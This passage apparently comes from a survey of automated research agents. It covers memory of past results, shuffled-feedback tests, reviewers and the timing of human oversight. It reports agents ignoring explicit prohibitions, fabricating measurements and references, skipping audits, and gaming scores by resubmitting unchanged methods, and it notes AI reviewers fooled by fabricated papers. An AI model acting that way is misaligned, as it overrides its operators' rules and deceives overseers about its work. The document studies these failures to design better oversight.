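Ning and colleagues also tested a single agent that had the record. It made 14 improvements, but while trying variations of one mathematical edit, it submitted 32 programs that failed the preliminary checks. Similarly, *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), a study of agents that improved a search system for telecom support tickets, reports that one agent often repeated experiments.

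Engineers at Amazon met the same problem when they used the autoresearch loop on book recommendations. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 220 experiments with two systems over twelve weeks. The first system turns each book into a list of numbers, so that books bought by the same customers have similar lists. Each trial took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics processors. The second sorts books into a hierarchy of groups, and its trials took 6 to 52 minutes on one processor. Each trial of the first system cost about 760 times as much as one of the second.

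The agents improved both systems. In the first, the six nearest books included the customer's next purchase 3.79% of the time after four engineer-weeks of manual tuning, and 6.90% after the agents' work. The 6.90% comes from the best of 11 test dates, and the average was 6.18%. In the second system, a measure of similarity among the books in each group rose from 0.348 to 0.735.

But the agents kept repeating known failures. The second system's instructions stated that 100 passes through the training data caused overfitting and told the agent not to test this again. The agent tested it anyway at least six times, reasoning each time that the circumstances were different. In the first system, about five trials repeated configurations already recorded as failures. Each trial took 9 to 19 hours, for a total of roughly 45 to 95 hours of computing. Chandran and colleagues had stored the findings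 where every new job would read them, which made repeats less frequent but did not stop them.

The agent's excuse can be valid. A model that overfits after 100 passes through a small dataset may not overfit on a larger one, and the engineers increased the amount of data during the project. This is another reason to record each finding with its dataset and model, so the agent can check whether anything relevant has changed.

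A designer who wants to rule something out can enforce the rule in software. In the first system, a reviewing agent originally described bugs in writing and left the research agent to fix them. In one run, the research agent put the same forbidden file operation back into the code six times in four iterations. The engineers replaced the reviewer with an agent that corrects the code itself before it runs. On its first use, the new agent fixed 14 bugs, including one that would have made a job meant for eight processors run on a single processor for more than ten hours.

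A program can also read the status labels and stop the loop after, for example, three identical failures in a row. Without such a check, one run of the second system continued through eleven consecutive failures, all caused by the evaluator exceeding its 600-second limit, until a person intervened.

The history can also show that a line of work has stopped producing improvements. In the first system, a critic read the history whenever the best score had risen by less than 8% over five trials. Once, it attributed the slow progress to the model's input and advised adding information about which books customers buy together. The score rose from 5.48% to 5.98% over the next three trials. Chandran and colleagues attribute the gain to this advice, but they had no parallel run without it, so they can't rule out that the research agent would have found the idea by itself.

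People can also learn from an agent's failures. In more than 150 trials of the second system, the agent never met all three usability targets at once. The engineers concluded that the targets conflicted and designed a solution outside the model.

#### Lessons that never reach the planner

Amazon's agent received the warning about overfitting, but in a system with several agents, a lesson may never reach the one that needs it. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes Sibyl, a system in which separate agents plan, run experiments, criticise and write. Early versions saved useful lessons to files, but the next plan often didn't use them.

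In one project, a pilot experiment ran for 54 minutes before showing that a proposed caching method had a 15.2-fold overhead. A ten-minute speed test could have shown the same thing. The lesson to run the speed test first helps only if it reaches the agent that schedules experiments.

Sibyl now sorts recurring problems by type and adds them to the instructions of the relevant agents. Problems with experiments go to the planner and the experimenter, and problems with analysis go to the supervisor and the critic. The memory contains 416 recurring problems, about half of which involve experiments, and each agent receives only a selection.

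To check whether lessons had any effect, Wang and colleagues searched Sibyl's files for changes in behaviour that they could trace to an earlier result. They found eight clear cases, with a median delay of one iteration and a maximum of three. In one, a project's thirteenth iteration exposed corrupted controls and hidden negative results, and the fourteenth added new checks and narrowed the claim.

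This is a useful way to inspect a system, but it's weak evidence that the system learns. Wang and colleagues both built Sibyl and chose the eight cases. They don't count the lessons that changed nothing, so the cases don't give a success rate. Even a clear trace can't show that the result caused the change, because the agent might have added the same checks anyway.

### Shuffling the results

A more direct test is to give the agent false results and see whether it does worse. Suppose an agent chooses 100 genes per round and eight are hits, meaning they have the effect it is looking for. In the shuffled condition, a program randomly reassigns the eight hit labels among the 100 genes before the agent sees the results. The prompt's format and length stay the same, and the evaluator still counts the real hits.

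When the labels are false, an agent that learns from its results should find fewer real hits in later rounds, while one that relies on what it already knew about genes should find about as many as before.

A third condition, with no results at all, makes it possible to split the benefit of feedback into two parts:

H_true − H_none = (H_true − H_shuffled) + (H_shuffled − H_none)

H is the average number of hits. The first part is the advantage of correct results over false ones. The second is the effect of having any results in the prompt, true or false. This effect could be positive if the longer prompt leads the model to use relevant biology, or negative if false results mislead the model, as evidence from the wrong run did in REFLEX.

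*Compressing the Validation Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on automated laboratories, describes a version of the test in which an agent passes if shuffling the labels changes its choices. This version is easier to pass, because an agent may react to its results without choosing any better. A language model's choices also vary from one run to the next, so the designer has to compare the change from shuffling with the variation between runs with the same labels.

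### Two studies that disagree

In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) applied the shuffled test to an existing agent that plans genetic experiments. The agent looked for genes that affect processes such as immune signalling, using five published datasets that each cover more than 18,000 genes. It chose 128 genes in each of five rounds. The table shows the average number of hits across the datasets, with five runs on each.

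| Model | True results | Shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

All three models did slightly better with false results, though differences this small probably mean nothing. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models chose genes from prior knowledge and did not adapt to the results.

The results did contain something to learn. Gupta and colleagues gave the same results to linear UCB, a statistical method that fits a simple model to the data and favours candidates that look promising or uncertain. The method described the genes using the two smaller language models' internal representations, so it had no extra biological information. Linear UCB beat the agent in eight of ten comparisons. On one dataset, it found 93 hits using Qwen's representations, while the Qwen agent found 33.

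Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, reached the opposite conclusion. Working at the company Owkin, they used a public collection of microscope images of cells in which one of about 8,000 genes had been switched off. For each of ten measured features, such as the brightness of the nucleus under a certain stain, the agent had to find genes that affect it. The agent chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds, and every condition had ten runs per feature. These are the averages with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

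| What the agent received | Hits |
|---|---|
| No agent, genes chosen at random | 11.0 |
| No results | 20.4 |
| Shuffled results | 18.4 |
| True results | 29.3 |
| True results, extra measurements and a list of hypotheses | 31.4 |

Wainrib and colleagues report that feedback raised discoveries per feature by 53.4%, comparing the last row with the agent that received no results. True results without the additions raised discoveries by about 44%, or 8.9 hits. By the formula above, the agent found 10.9 more hits with true results than with false ones, and 2.0 fewer with false results than with none. The latter difference was not statistically significant.

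With the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average was 20.1 hits without results and 21.8 with them, which was not a significant difference either.

#### Explaining the difference

The two studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Gupta and colleagues | Wainrib and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the shuffled test | Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2 7B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Rounds | 5 | 10 |
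| Share of the genes tested | Under 4% | About 12.5% |
| Runs per condition | 5 on each of 5 datasets | 10 on each of 10 features |
| Help in using the results | No outside tools | A list of the most common opening letters in the names of hits |

The larger number of runs can't be the main reason Wainrib and colleagues detected the effect, though they suggest it helped. Their agent found 59% more hits with true results than with shuffled ones. An effect of that size would have been obvious in the earlier study even with five runs, because it would have given Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 32 extra hits. The model actually found one fewer hit with true results than with shuffled ones.

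The choice of model is a better explanation, because the older model barely benefited from feedback in Wainrib and colleagues' study either. One reason is that it often ignored the list of available genes. When it had feedback, about 45% of its proposals were real genes that weren't on the list, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6. The software replaced those proposals with randomly chosen genes.

Random choices produce about 1.1 hits per 100 genes, so if 450 of Sonnet 4.5's 1,000 choices were random, they would account for about five of its 21.8 hits. The other 550 would have produced about 17 hits, or 3.1 per 100. The same rough calculation also gives 3.1 for Sonnet 4.6. This comparison favors Sonnet 4.5, because the first few hundred choices include the easiest hits. Still, Sonnet 4.5 may have learned more from its results than its total suggests, then lost much of the benefit to invalid choices.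 Sonnet 4.6 may also have better biological knowledge or handle long prompts better, as Wainrib and colleagues point out.

How much true results help also depends on the task. On one feature, they raised the number of hits from 17.0 to 43.1, and on another only from 12.8 to 14.3. Genes often work in families, so one hit can point to several others. The list of opening letters made these relationships easier to notice, since related genes often have similar names. The advantage of true results also grew from round to round, so a five-round test would have shown less of it.

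Nobody has yet run Sonnet 4.6 on Gupta and colleagues' datasets, which would help to separate the effect of the model from that of the task. Until then, the safest reading is that some models can learn from experimental results in some tasks, but a designer can't assume that a new combination of model and task will allow this. Both studies also used results from existing datasets. A real laboratory would add delays and errors, and Wainrib and colleagues accept that these could reduce the benefit.

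### Whether written reflections add anything

The best-performing agent in Wainrib and colleagues' study kept a list of hypotheses, each with a confidence level, a status such as "weakened" or "abandoned", and the evidence for it. It rewrote the list after every round. This agent found 2.1 more hits than the one that received only the results. But it also received data on how each gene affected other features of the cell, so the comparison can't show whether the gain came from the written hypotheses or the extra data.

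Gupta and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in a second experiment, where the language model named a few promising candidates and a program filled the rest of each round with similar ones. One version of the model wrote a reflection and a research plan before choosing, and the other gave only its choices. Both saw the true results. Across five models and eight datasets of genes and molecules, the version with reflection found more hits in 17 of 40 comparisons. It did better on all five gene datasets with Llama 3.1 8B and worse on all five with Claude 4 Sonnet. Reflection isn't a reliable improvement here, and its value depends on the model.

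These reflections concerned a single campaign, meaning a series of experiments with one goal. An agent might benefit more from carrying its reflections into the next campaign. Tan, Tsang and Qian tested this in *Does Verbal Self-Reflection Transfer to Long-Horizon Scientific Discovery?*, using *MADE* (2026), a benchmark for discovering materials. In *MADE*, an agent proposes crystal structures, receives a calculated energy for each and tries to find new stable compounds within a limited number of queries.

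Across eight campaigns for each of 30 chemical systems, reflections from earlier campaigns raised the number of new stable materials per campaign by 4.6 with Qwen3-30B and by 6.5 with Qwen3.5-122B, both open models. The yield also tended to rise from one campaign to the next, which would be unlikely if the gains were just luck.

The reflections also led the agent to spend more of its queries on families of compounds that were already close to stable and to explore fewer compositions. Tan and colleagues warn that this could make the agent settle on a poor region too early where stable materials are rare, though they did not test such cases directly. The agent also sometimes ignored its own reflections, much as Amazon's agent ignored its instructions.

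A reflection that names a promising family of compounds contains both earlier results and an interpretation of them, so a plain table of those results might have produced some of the same gain.

### A test with four conditions

A designer can test the effects of results and reflection together by running the agent in four conditions, with true or shuffled results and with reflection on or off. Each condition should have the same number of experiments and the same limit on model calls. If reflection uses extra calls, the agent without reflection should be able to use that many calls to consider more candidates.

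Let Y be the average outcome, with T for true results, S for shuffled results, R for reflection and 0 for no reflection. The amount by which reflection increases the agent's use of correct results is

I = (Y_TR − Y_SR) − (Y_T0 − Y_S0)

The table shows some invented outcomes, in hits per campaign.

| True, reflection | True, no reflection | Shuffled, reflection | Shuffled, no reflection | I | Likely meaning |
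|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 | The agent learns from results, and reflection adds nothing |
| 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | The agent needs reflection to learn from results |
| 25 | 20 | 25 | 20 | 0 | Reflection helps without using the results, perhaps by recalling more background knowledge |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | The agent relies on what it already knew |
| 30 | 25 | 12 | 20 | 13 | Reflection strengthens the effect of whatever the agent reads, true or false |

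In the first case, the designer can remove reflection to save model calls. In the fourth, the agent might as well choose all its experiments at the start, or leave the later choices to a statistical method. In the last case, reflection is worth keeping, but errors in the record will do more damage, so the designer should check the measurements more carefully.

#### Running the test

The check is easiest to run on a past project with known outcomes, since looking up a result is much cheaper than repeating an experiment. Wainrib and colleagues paid about $1.50 in model fees per campaign. At that price, four conditions with ten runs on each of ten targets would cost around $600. The model may have seen the published data in training, but that would affect all four conditions.

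The program should shuffle labels within each round, so that the agent still sees the correct number of successes. It should then keep each false label fixed, because the agent may otherwise notice that its history has changed. The agent also must not be able to repeat an experiment and discover the true result.

An agent that edits a program presents another difficulty, because the current best version shows which changes worked. Ning and colleagues had to leave this information in place when they removed the record. The simplest approach is to let the gate use true scores in every condition and shuffle only the scores in the record. The test then measures how much the record helps beyond what the current program shows. The shuffle should include only completed trials, since the agent would easily spot a false score attached to a crash.

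One run per condition isn't enough. If the number of hits per run has a standard deviation of five, ten runs per condition give a standard error of about 2.2 for the difference between two conditions. The standard error for I, which combines four averages, is about 3.2 with ten runs per condition and about 2.2 with 20. Testing several targets is also better than doing many runs on one. Wainrib and colleagues averaged the runs for each feature before comparing the ten features, because repeated runs on one feature can't show whether the agent would learn on another.

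A condition with no results is worth adding because false results can do harm. On the three hardest features in Wainrib and colleagues' study, shuffled results reduced hits by 26% to 41% compared with no results. Comparing only true and shuffled results would have exaggerated the benefit of feedback on those features.

The designer should also compare the agent with a standard optimiser that is given the same number of experiments. *Do Language Models Provide Useful Priors for Autonomous Scientific Search?* made this comparison on a mathematical test problem with five random seeds. The language model did better than random search but much worse than an established statistical optimiser. Combining the language model with the optimiser gave the best average result, but results varied greatly between seeds. An agent can therefore pass the shuffled test and still learn less from its results than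 a simpler program would.

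## Using reviewers where no quick experiment can decide

A research agent also has to make decisions that no quick test can settle, such as which question is worth answering and whether a paper's claims follow from its results. In safety research, it may have to judge whether a plan for controlling an AI system would work. The answer may become clear only years later, or only when the plan fails. Until then, the designer has to use a reviewer's opinion in place of a measurement.

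### What makes a reviewer independent

A reviewer needs judgement and evidence that are independent of the agent, but many reviewers have only one. A different model has no independent evidence if it reads only the finished paper, and giving a copy of the agent's model access to the logs doesn't make its judgement independent.

| Reviewer | Independence of judgement | Independence of evidence |
|---|---|---|
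| Copy of the agent's model, reading the paper | Very little | None |
| Different model, reading the paper | Some | None |
| Several different models, reading the paper | Somewhat more, though they share many errors | None |
| Model with access to code and logs | Depends on the model | High, if the agent can't edit the logs |
| Person at set points in the project | Usually the highest | Depends on what the person inspects |

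*Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) examines how 21 research systems validate their work. It lists AI Scientist-v2's validator as internal automated evaluation, which puts that system near the top of the table. ARIS uses review across Claude, Codex and GPT-style models. This is better, but in the study described earlier, nine different models were worth only about 2.2 independent votes.

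Giving copies of one model different roles can still help. *AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent in which one copy proposes bold hypotheses, another considers feasibility and a third looks for weaknesses. Three more copies later debate the results. Removing these debates lowered the average quality of the agent's papers by 1.37 points out of 10. The roles probably prompt objections that the model could have raised anyway, so they don't help with errors that every copy would make.

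### When the reviewer reads only the paper

The AI Scientist, a research agent released in 2024, used an automated reviewer to assess its finished papers. Its successor, AI Scientist-v2, produced the first entirely AI-written paper to pass peer review at a workshop, according to *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so a submission picked at random would probably have got in too. The acceptance showed that an agent could write a passable workshop paper, but it is weak evidence that the research was good.

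Zhang and colleagues studied the quality of such papers with ResearchArena, a simple framework in which ordinary coding agents carry out whole research projects. Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code each attempted 13 computer science topics three times, producing 117 papers in total. An automated reviewer from Stanford scored the papers from 0 to 10 without seeing the code or data. It also scored 200 human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

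The reviewer's scores barely distinguished the human papers that ICLR had accepted from those it had rejected. The accepted papers averaged 5.59 and the rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points, while the gap in the human reviewers' scores was 1.52. The human scores had an advantage, since the conference used them to decide which papers to accept. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, between the two groups, but with so small a gap this is weak evidence that the agent was writing at the level of a typical human submission.

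The reviewer's written recommendations were favourable for 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so the chance that a paper with a favourable recommendation was accepted is

(0.32 × 0.76) / (0.32 × 0.76 + 0.68 × 0.52) ≈ 41%

A favourable review therefore raises the chance only from 32% to 41%. The increase may be even smaller for an agent's paper, because Zhang and colleagues found that the reviewer rewarded polished framing and plausible ideas that would not work.

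Deliberate deception makes the problem worse. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers in adversarial settings. It also cites evidence that rewording a paper without changing its content can alter an AI reviewer's score. An agent that keeps revising until such a reviewer approves may improve only the presentation, as GPT-3.5 did with the application essays.

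Telling a reviewer model to be stricter can help it catch unsound proposals, but it can also make it reject sound ones. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognise unsound research proposals. Judged against expert opinions, Llama 3.3 70B identified all the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With an aggressive prompt, it caught 55.6% of the unsound proposals but wrongly rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. If half of all proposals were unsound, the aggressive prompt would reduce the unsound share of approved proposals from 49% to 37%.

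### When the reviewer can open the code and logs

Zhang and colleagues next had all three agents review every paper with read-only access to its code, logs and results. Two of the researchers also inspected each project by hand. The average score fell for every agent, and none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading conference. The last four columns show the share of papers with each problem.

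| Agent | Score, paper only | Score with files | Paper contradicts files | False references | Too little evidence | Departs from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% | 18% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% | 21% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% | 33% |

One of Claude Code's papers described tests on 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. In one of Kimi Code's projects, the program produced its "measurements" by adding random variation to results written into its code in advance. A reviewer who saw only the paper would have been unlikely to find either problem.

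Access to the files also cut Claude Code's lead over Codex from 0.52 points to 0.09. Codex seldom misreported its results, partly because it ran small experiments and often presented them as pilot studies. It reported more honestly, but its papers frequently had too little evidence to support a general conclusion.

The reviewers differed widely in strictness. Across the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.9, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.7. A score of 5 would therefore be well above average for Codex but below average for Kimi Code. Before setting a pass mark, a designer should have each reviewer score papers of known quality.

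Codex also scored its own papers a full point above Claude Code's, while the other two reviewers scored Claude Code's about half a point higher. This could be self-preference, but Codex's papers contradicted their files least often, and a strict reviewer might reasonably give that more weight.

#### What access still misses

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* also reports an experiment by Luo and colleagues on hidden flaws in the work of two research systems. Audits based on the paper alone were correct 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing on a balanced set of cases. With access to records of the work, they were correct 81.5% of the time, which still left nearly one verdict in five wrong.

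In *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), researchers planted defects in research records and asked an automated auditor to find them. It caught all 23 fabricated claims, which cited experiments that didn't exist, but only 22% of "orphan" experiments, which weren't linked to any claim. An auditor can find a fabricated claim by looking up the experiment it cites, but to find an orphan it has to notice that something is missing from the argument. It could therefore miss an unfavourable result that an agent left out of its argument.

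*ScientistOne* (2026) presents a research agent designed to link its claims to evidence, along with an audit of papers from five systems.

| System | Reported scores confirmed | False references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
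| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

ScientistOne's developers ran this audit, and they chose checks that suit what their system was built to do. They also warn that AI Scientist-v2 is mismatched to the tasks, which makes its result in the last column unfair. People confirmed every problem flagged in the first two columns but only a sample of the judgements about methods. The audit is therefore better evidence that the other systems make these errors than that ScientistOne is the best of the five.

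AutoResearchClaw, like SAGE, checks the numbers in its papers against a register of its own measurements, but the audit still confirmed only five of its 12 scores. A number can match the agent's log and still fail an outside check.

An auditor can also be too critical to act as a gate. *Agon* (2026) describes a research system that ran without an auditor for 22 iterations because its planning agent had written that no audit was needed. By then it had spent $579, and nobody had investigated 19 test runs with success rates of zero. The developers added an auditor after a person noticed problems, but none of its audits returned a clean pass. Its findings were useful, but an agent that waited for its approval would never finish. A gate should instead depend on whether the agent has fixed each confirmed problem.

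### When a person should step in

People can review only a small part of what an agent produces, so the designer has to choose when to involve them. Liu and colleagues compared seven schedules of human guidance for AutoResearchClaw on ten machine-learning topics. A paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10. The average score covers only the topics that produced a valid paper.

| When the agent received guidance | Valid papers | Average score | Accepted papers |
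|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Literature, experimental design, final check | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Literature, hypotheses, design, analysis, draft, final check | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Eight boundaries between phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| All 23 stages | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |
| Literature, hypotheses, design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Analysis, draft, final check | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |

Intervening at six well-chosen points gave better results than intervening at all 23 stages, where most interventions only approved what the agent had done. Liu and colleagues report an acceptance rate of 87.5% for the six-point schedule, or seven of its eight valid papers. Two other topics produced no valid paper, so the rate across all topics is seven out of ten.

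Early and late guidance corrected different problems. Before one experiment, guidance cut the design from 240 combinations to 60, which the agent had time to run. After an experiment, guidance could make the claims match the results but couldn't supply missing evidence. This may be why only six topics produced a valid paper when all the guidance came late.

One project compared ways of splitting a small dataset to choose between models. Without guidance, the agent reported exactly zero bias for all eight methods. The numbers passed its check against the register because the program had produced them. The agent received an automatic warning that the conditions were identical, but continued. With guidance to check that the methods gave different outcomes, it obtained usable comparisons.

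However, the "human" guidance in this study was scripted. A real reviewer would have to notice the problem in time, and might pay less attention by the twentieth request for approval. The result shows how much good advice helps at each point, but not how often people would give it. The study also covered only ten topics, so the six-point schedule's lead over the three-point one is a difference of two papers.

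The quality scores deserve some suspicion too. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues removed the check on reported numbers, and the number of accepted papers rose from three to five. People inspected those five and found that three contained values no experiment had produced.

### Alignment research with and without a measurement

Only some problems in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, have good measurements. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests).

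For each failure, five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods for a small open model and tested each with about 30 minutes of training. The score for one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

Raising a score from 60% to 80%, for example, achieves half of the possible improvement. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks. A method that brought no improvement on one benchmark scored zero overall, so an agent couldn't succeed by exploiting a single weak benchmark.

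A separate program scored the trained models, and the agents never saw the test questions. Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark for each failure completely hidden. Before each run, another model read the agents' code to check that they had followed the rules and described their method accurately, but only the benchmarks determined whether the method worked.

The agents' best method improved the model's score on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents did no better when they started from the researchers' ideas.

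The contest was unequal because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150 scored methods and therefore partly luck. Chen and colleagues make both points and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. Still, agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150, so the same money buys many more attempts from agents wherever a benchmark can rank the results.

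Chen and colleagues also detected cheating by the agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, which they excluded. In some of these runs, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise.

#### Choosing between proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can judge safety research before anyone carries it out. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals written by a model. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points out of five higher than the other. A model has to pick the proposal the researcher preferred.

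The best model in the original study, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another expert would do so 77% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error for each model is about ten percentage points, so even 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, though both were among the strongest models on general agent tests.

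Part of the difficulty was that the models sometimes seemed to judge proposals by how well they answered their research question, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Baig and colleagues found that this seemed to drive 42% of the models' judgements when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, compared with 5% for other pairs. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs with different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question.

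Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. A designer can likewise hide the original assignment from a reviewer judging a proposal's merit. The models also changed their estimates by up to 25 points when the proposals appeared in reverse order, so a reviewer should see each pair in both orders.

The two studies are compatible. Chen and colleagues' agents could rely on benchmarks to identify the best of their 150 methods. Without a benchmark, the agent's own choice becomes the weak point. In *rTaste* (2026), agents proposed five inexpensive experiments to follow up a new paper and then picked one. There was no evidence that their pick was better than the first one they wrote down. An agent that can't tell which proposals are good won't benefit from generating more of them.

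### How reliable the experts are

The experts' choices are themselves a noisy standard. When the researchers in *TASTE* first scored proposals alone, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement reached 77% because Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their scores in pairs and then kept only confident judgements with a large difference in score. The 77% therefore applies to the clearest cases, and experts would agree less often on an ordinary pair of proposals.

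A simple model shows what these figures could mean. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two experts each identify it with probability q, independently of each other. They agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

An agreement rate of 53% gives q ≈ 62%, and 77% gives q ≈ 87%. If 87% of the benchmark's labels are right, a perfect judge would score 87%, and a model that matches 60% of the labels would choose the better proposal about 64% of the time. On these assumptions, noise in the labels reduces the measured gap between models and experts from 23 points to 17.

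But the ten experts may not be independent, because they all came from two safety organisations and may share mistaken beliefs. Their agreement would then overstate how often they are right, and a model might lose points for a better judgement than theirs. The labels record what the experts preferred, and nobody knows which projects would have succeeded.

The human estimate is uncertain too. Baig and colleagues obtained the 77% by combining scores from researchers who had often read only one proposal in the pair. The figure is 83% in cases where another researcher had scored both proposals, but these cover just 50 pairs. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 produced little reasoning text and couldn't search the web. More time might improve both the researchers' judgments and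 the model's.

The recorded discussions suggest that more time would resolve only some disagreements. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. A second reading or a literature search could correct these. But 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems would behave, and 21% from different views on how much to value qualities such as importance and novelty. An experiment might settle some disagreements about behaviour, but the disagreements about value are partly about what the research is for, which someone responsible for the project has to decide.

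Published research offers another standard. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals based on the literature up to 2025 with the papers that researchers published in 2026. This comparison rewards a model for predicting what a field will do, even if the field is making a mistake. In the same study, experts compared proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in their expected chance of success, so a reviewer who is easily impressed by good writing would miss the most important difference.

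### Where human review is most needed

Where a benchmark can score the work, people are most useful before the agent starts, because they have to decide what the benchmark should measure and keep part of it hidden. A model with access to both a paper and its files is well suited to checking whether they match. People can then inspect the problems it finds and a random sample of the papers it passes. Planting a few known errors would also help show how many the reviewers miss, whether they are models or people.

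No quick experiment can decide which question to study, how to interpret ambiguous results or whether a safety plan is sound. Human time is most valuable for these judgements, because models have the weakest record on them and a mistake can waste a whole project or make a dangerous system look safe. Rejecting a research question before the first experiment also saves far more work than rejecting the finished paper.

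Human reviewers can miss errors too. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated safety research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident in a safety plan that doesn't work. Adding reviewers helps little if they all read the same persuasive summary.

For the most important judgements, at least two people should examine the evidence and write down their conclusions and confidence before they see each other's views or the model's. They can then discuss their differences, as the researchers in *TASTE* did. If they still disagree about whether a safety plan is sound, the agent should treat the plan as unproven rather than average their scores, which would hide the disagreement. The diamond team similarly treated a run with failed controls as inconclusive.
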